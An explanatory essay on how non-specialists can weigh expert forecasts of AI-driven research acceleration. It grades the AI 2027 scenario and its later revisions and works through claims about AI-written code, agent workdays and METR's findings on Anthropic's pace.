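Formal qualifications don't help much in judging forecasters. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND. That ranking shows skill at estimating probabilities for questions whose answers soon become known, but it is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting fully automated AI research, which nobody has ever observed.

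Interests can distort results badly. Goldman cites a review of economic studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Nearly everyone in the AI debate has money, reputation or a cause at stake, so interests rarely separate the two sides that clearly. Goldman also warns that a whole field can share a bias, which outsiders find hard to detect. For instance, people who expect AI to change little are less likely to spend years forecasting it.

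### The record of *AI 2027*

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of their expertise, because laypeople can often check predictions they couldn't have made themselves. For example, someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the day predicted.

AI forecasts take longer to check and are often less clear. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. Of the essay's eight major predictions, three were on track after two years, one was clearly wrong, and four couldn't yet be judged.

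*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains many numerical predictions with dates. Published in April 2025, it described AI automating coding early in 2027 and an intelligence explosion later that year, slightly earlier than its authors expected. Kokotajlo's median date for the explosion, the date he thought it equally likely to come before or after, was already 2028, and others on the team expected it later.

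In December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its forecasters' previous model had. A major reason was that they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. They later moved their dates closer again.

| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
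| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

SAR is the harder milestone, so the dates moved even more than the table suggests.

Early in 2026, the team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as forecast. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, one of the worst misses. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

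The 65% figure depends on how AI Futures Project combined the results. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, the team averaged within categories first, a reasonable choice that gave a less flattering result. The team also judged most of the scenario's descriptions of events to be on pace, but these are easier to grade generously, and at least one described something that was already true when the scenario came out.

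At 65% of the predicted pace, the explosion would have begun in late 2027 and finished by mid-2029. The team expected growth in chips and staff to slow, so it moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later, the same forecasters estimated that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam compares the scenario with OpenAI's internal task lengths at 80% success and finds that actual progress is falling further behind it. Progress can be ahead of the scenario on one measure and behind on another, so a single verdict on the scenario's accuracy would hide these differences.

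### When a change of mind is a good sign

HotNews reported the longer timelines in January 2026 under a headline about Kokotajlo changing his mind. A forecaster who responds to new evidence is better than one who never does, though readers may take the change as an admission of failure. A good forecaster's next revision should be hard to predict. If someone says every year that AI will automate research in three years, both readers and the forecaster can guess next year's forecast. The AI Futures Project's dates don't show this pattern, since they have moved in both directions.

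It also helps to know why a forecaster revised a forecast. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project gave several reasons for moving its dates closer. Some were measurements, such as faster growth in METR's time horizons. Another was a judgement by Kokotajlo, who had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years but reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, a third of the total shift.

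In a comment under AI Futures Project's spring update, another forecaster gave some dates, then changed them after thinking more carefully, adding that the views "aren't that stable on reflection". A difference of a few months between forecasts made this way may mean nothing.

The November revision was much larger. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing probabilities beforehand, which let everyone see that even their fastest forecast had given less than a 4% chance of what METR reported. Good forecasters will see a few such surprises over many predictions. Still, if a rival had given the same result a 40% chance, readers should trust the rival's model more than before, relative to theirs.

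Readers also have reasons to be cautious. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described its forecasters as "somewhat more confident" in their forecasts, which they abandoned less than three months later. A big surprise often makes experts disagree more about what comes next, but these forecasters' dates for SAR moved closer together. The evidence may be strong enough to justify this agreement, or they may all be relying on the same report.

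thezvi argues that many of these revisions were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying that AI was speeding up their research. That criticism is partly fair, but a forecaster who waits for independent confirmation of a company's claims is following Goldman's advice about interests.

### Forecasts that were too low

Moderate forecasters have been wrong too. In early 2025, Greenblatt thought AI might improve very fast that year, perhaps reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress had fallen well short of that and had been only about 50% faster than the historical rate.

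He then expected AI progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025. By April he expected it to be much faster, as he explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He had thought that AI's time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks would be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be about 20 times as long. Cotra also found that she had underestimated AI. She made her predictions for 2026 in mid-January, and only weeks later she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that those for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

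Even a numerical forecast is hard to grade when experts disagree about what happened. According to thezvi, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That is far too low compared with the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derive from METR's report. But if Ord's lower estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is right, the factor was about 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's range.

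In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, which it defined as having intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make this definition precise enough to test, and doubted that the forecast would come true. The deadline is now close, but people can use the forecast to judge Anthropic only if they agree on what counts as matching a Nobel Prize winner across a field.

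### What surveys ask

A survey can include forecasters from more than one circle, and its results can show whether a group tends to guess too high or too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines one such survey. Respondents overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, expecting 88% when it reached 81%, but they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

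In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. These dates do not necessarily conflict with SAR in 2027, because SAR has to be excellent only at AI research, while the panel's milestone also includes occupations such as law, management and therapy.

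The word "every" alone can move a date by many years. If AI had a 90% chance of mastering each of 20 occupations by some date, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 12% chance of mastering them all. The panel also answered about six months before METR's report. Even so, someone who expects SAR in 2027 to lead quickly to AI that is better than people at nearly everything disagrees with the panel and should explain why the remaining steps would be so fast.

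Anthropic published a comparison of its own staff with the US public in October 2026. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve. Anthropic's employees work with the newest models and see more evidence about the pace of improvement than the public does, but they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, and spend their days with colleagues who made the same choice.

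## How a non-specialist can check a claim

Goldman's criteria help a reader decide which expert to trust. Readers can also check an individual claim about AI self-improvement, often with only a search engine and a calculator. These six steps work for enthusiasts' and sceptics' claims alike:

1. Restate the claim with its quantity, unit, baseline and date. If one of these is missing, the same figure can describe a huge change or a trivial one.
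2. Decide how far the claim goes: that AI writes much of the code, that it makes researchers faster, that the company's models improve faster overall, or that progress runs away. People often present evidence for one of these as evidence for the next.
3. Ask which input must grow for the claim to hold, such as chips, data or money. A trend can't continue for long without the inputs that drive it.
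4. Find the test's success rate, type of task, budget and margin of error. Changing any of them can change the result several times over.
5. Find out what the publisher withheld and who else has checked the claim. Publishers choose which results to release.
6. Ask what each side would expect to see within a year. If both expect the same thing, the claim can't help anyone choose between them.

### Units, baselines and inputs

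An unclear unit can move a forecast by a year or more. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a guide for policymakers, Fox expects AI to complete week-long tasks in 2028 and month-long tasks in 2029 if the trend continues. When Fox wrote, the best model had a time horizon of 12 hours, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. The forecast dates are consistent with a calendar week of 168 hours. But METR measures the time people spend working on a task, and a working week has about 40 hours. At the same doubling time, AI would complete 40-hour tasks early in 2027.

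Readers can also mistake the baseline of a claim. In METR's survey of AI use, people estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026 as it would have been without AI. The same people put the figure for March 2025 at 1.3 times, so the estimated gain over the year was about 50%, not a doubling.

If someone predicts that a company's research will soon be ten times as fast, a reader can estimate how much extra labour or compute that would take. Kwa cites a rough formula by Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times compute to the power of 0.45. With the same chips, the company's researchers would have to become about 66 times as productive. With three times as many chips, they would still have to become about 27 times as productive. The formula may be wrong, but anyone making the prediction should be able to explain where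 that much extra labour or compute would come from.

### What the test measured

A non-specialist can check a claim about AI progress by asking how closely the test tasks resemble the work in the claim. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why METR's original time-horizon study didn't show that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years, although many people read it that way. METR's messiness ratings for its longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and never went above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Today's models are far better than those in the study, but readers should still make this comparison.

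Budgets matter most when a test compares AI with people. In Anthropic's safety research project, two researchers and a group of Claude agents looked for ways a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, but they worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 worth of compute. If each researcher worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as much working time. The result can still be impressive, but it doesn't show that the agents were four times as good as people.

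A reader should also ask how many attempts failed. METR (2026) warns that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased towards successes, which makes it hard to generalise from them.

### Reading laterally

A reader usually has to leave the page containing a claim to find out who else has checked it. Lateral reading means opening new browser tabs to see what others say about a source before spending much time on it.

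In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge websites. One task was to compare articles about bullying from two medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main US professional body for children's doctors. The American College of Pediatricians is a much smaller group that broke away after the Academy supported adoption by same-sex couples.

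All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but only five of the historians and five of the students did. The historians and students tended to stay on the page and judge it by things like its layout and references, while the fact-checkers soon left the page to look up the organisations.

Other people can learn this habit. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, McGrew and colleagues (2022) studied 499 high-school students in one US school district. Students who had six 50-minute lessons on lateral reading became significantly better at judging online sources than students in comparable classes. But these studies mostly tested whether people could find out who was behind a website and whether to trust it, so a fact-checker could quickly learn what METR is and still not know whether its estimate is right.

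For a claim about AI, lateral reading is most useful for finding the original source, its critics and its funding. For example, someone checking METR's report can learn from NDTV how METR is funded, and from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

The search can also make a claim look better confirmed than it is. ETV Bharat and NDTV covered METR's report in almost the same words, and NDTV notes that its article came from a syndicated feed, so the two articles count as one piece of reporting.

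Sometimes the results behind a claim were judged by another AI. Anthropic wrote that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. According to a caption, another copy of Claude decided which sessions had succeeded. The rise may well be real, but an outside check would make it more convincing.

### A checklist for news reports

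*A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) lists common faults in news coverage. Kapoor and Narayanan compiled it from more than 50 articles in five publications, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*.

| Type of fault | The 18 pitfalls |
|---|---|
| Misleading comparisons with people | Describing AI as acting independently; pictures of robots; likening AI to human intelligence; likening its performance to human skills |
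| Exaggerated, false or untestable claims | Hyperbole; uncritical comparisons with events such as the Industrial Revolution; unjustified predictions; false claims about what AI can do; misreported studies; grand terms for ordinary operations |
| Too much trust in interested parties | Treating company staff as neutral; repeating publicity terms |
| Missing limitations | Leaving limitations out; playing them down; presenting them as the view of "skeptics"; playing down human labour; performance figures without caveats; treating AI as impossible to understand |

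A 2019 CNN article was headlined "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease". The study behind it had found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. An expert told CNN that this was the real story, but the article quoted the expert only near the end. According to Princeton CITP, Kapoor and two co-authors advise journalists in a later guide to question the data behind a claim.

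The checklist can show that a claim has weak support, but the claim may still be true. As an example of an unjustified prediction, Kapoor and Narayanan cite a 2021 New York Times article which said chatbots "will eventually become truly conversational". The article gave no evidence for this, but ChatGPT came out two months after the checklist. The warning against describing AI as acting independently is also dated, now that agents complete some long tasks without help.

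All 18 pitfalls make AI sound too impressive or too mysterious. An article that understates AI's abilities could avoid every one of them, so readers need the six steps for sceptical articles too.

### "Over 80% of our code is written by AI"

Anthropic claimed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines the company added to its production code in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

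To see how much faster Claude could make someone's work, suppose a job takes 30 hours, 10 of them spent coding, and Claude takes over 80% of the coding, or eight hours. If its code needed no checking, the job would take 22 hours, which is 1.36 times as fast. If checking and repairs took four hours, it would be only 1.15 times as fast, and if they took eight, the job would still take 30 hours. Even if Claude wrote all the code instantly and perfectly, the other 20 hours of work would limit the speed-up to 1.5 times.

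This calculation leaves out the extra code engineers may write in the time they save. In Kwa's simplest model, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is a third of the work, an engineer who produces eight times as much code would get about twice as much research done.

That may be too high, because AI tends to use more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for tasks on which they could use AI, although Kwa calls this estimate sketchy. Correcting for the extra code reduces the gain from 2 to about 1.6. By Greenblatt's formula, the company's overall speed-up would be about 1.3. These figures leave out any help AI gives with the other two-thirds of the work.

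The amount of code has grown elsewhere too. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025 and was on course for 14 billion in 2026. That increase doesn't show that software was improving 14 times as fast.

Anthropic's claim is sound as a statement about who writes the code. The 80% figure doesn't measure how much faster the engineers work, and it is even weaker evidence of how fast the models improve.

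### "3.1 agent-workdays per human workday"

Based on OpenAI's description of its research organisation in mid-August 2026, eWeek calculates that the agents there ran for a total of 24.8 hours for every eight hours a person worked. OpenAI counts everyone in the organisation as a researcher, including some who manage projects or build infrastructure.

Total running time can overstate what agents achieve, because it includes failed attempts, but it can also understate their work. An agent that takes half an hour to finish a job that would take a person four hours does half a day's work but adds only a sixteenth of a workday to the total. A more informative measure would be how many finished tasks researchers accepted and how long those tasks would have taken a person.

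Growth can't continue at this rate for long unless running agents becomes much cheaper. Before June, agents ran for less time than people worked, so the ratio of agent time to human time at least tripled in about two and a half months. After another year at that pace, it would be roughly 200 times as high. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and 200 times that is $120,000 a day.

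The figure is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers adopted agents very quickly in the summer of 2026. It measures the use of AI rather than its results, so it doesn't show that the researchers became three or four times as productive. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than such figures.

### "Two years of progress in one"

This claim comes from METR's study of Anthropic. NDTV quotes METR as writing that the company seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025. A "year of progress" therefore means a year at Anthropic's own earlier pace, measured by scores on tasks whose results are fairly easy to check.

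The figure is easier to judge in months, with its margins of error.

| How METR calculated it | Months of earlier progress made in 12 months |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 23 (95% interval 18 to 34) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 13 to 35 |
| Including other companies' models | 17 |

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and METR's staff disagreed among themselves about parts of the assessment.

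The next year's scores will help show what kind of acceleration this is. If Ord is right that one large training run caused a single jump, Anthropic's scores should rise at about 1.4 times the old pace. They should rise at about 1.9 times the old pace if the acceleration is lasting but not growing, and faster than that if each improvement speeds up the next. The margins of error are so wide that a single year might not be enough to distinguish 1.4 from 1.9, but it would probably be enough to distinguish 1.4 from 3.

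A careful reader can accept that Anthropic's models have probably been improving faster than before on well-specified tasks, perhaps twice as fast. This claim covers the past year at one company and doesn't imply that the next year will bring four years of progress.

### "AI manages only minutes of real research"

Sceptics can base this claim on Naam's figures, in which agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. But the claim leaves out the success rate, and at a 50% success rate, OpenAI's figures imply tasks that would take a person more than two hours.

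The 16-minute figure is the time a person would need, and Fox notes that AI is usually much faster. Readers may also take "manages" to mean that agents stop working after 16 minutes, which is incorrect.

The two sides should expect different results over the next year. Between March and October 2026, the task length at 80% success rose from about 13 minutes to 17. At the same percentage growth rate, it would be about 27 minutes in October 2027. If it doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons have, it would be nearly three hours.

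Naam's figures support a narrower claim, that researchers can't yet give an agent an arbitrary request and rely on the result. This is a good argument against the claim that AI can already replace AI researchers, but it does little to refute the claim that AI makes them faster, because an agent that often fails can still save time.

### When the decisive evidence is secret

These steps can show that a claim goes beyond its evidence, but a poorly supported claim may still be true. They also can't reveal invented data or measure something that nobody has measured, such as how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

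Secrecy is a more serious problem, because a reader can judge the public evidence carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion. In spring 2026, Todd looked at benchmark scores, staff productivity and the price of compute, and concluded that AI probably hadn't yet caused a large acceleration. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on the existing trend of Epoch AI's public index, so his conclusion was reasonable given the public evidence. By November, METR had seen scores for three unreleased models and concluded that Anthropic's pace had probably doubled. Some of the acceleration may have happened after Todd wrote, but outsiders couldn't have seen it either way.

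Readers can at least find out which conclusions depend on hidden evidence. METR described the redactions that mattered for its conclusions, partly in a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders can therefore criticize parts of the benchmark estimate, as Ord did, but they can't examine the analysis behind METR's statement that it saw no significant bottlenecks ahead. For that statement, they can only decide how much to trust METR, using the kinds of evidence Goldman lists.

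Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test it themselves and compare the results with the company's claims. But by then the research that produced the model is over, and the company may already be using a better model to build the next one.
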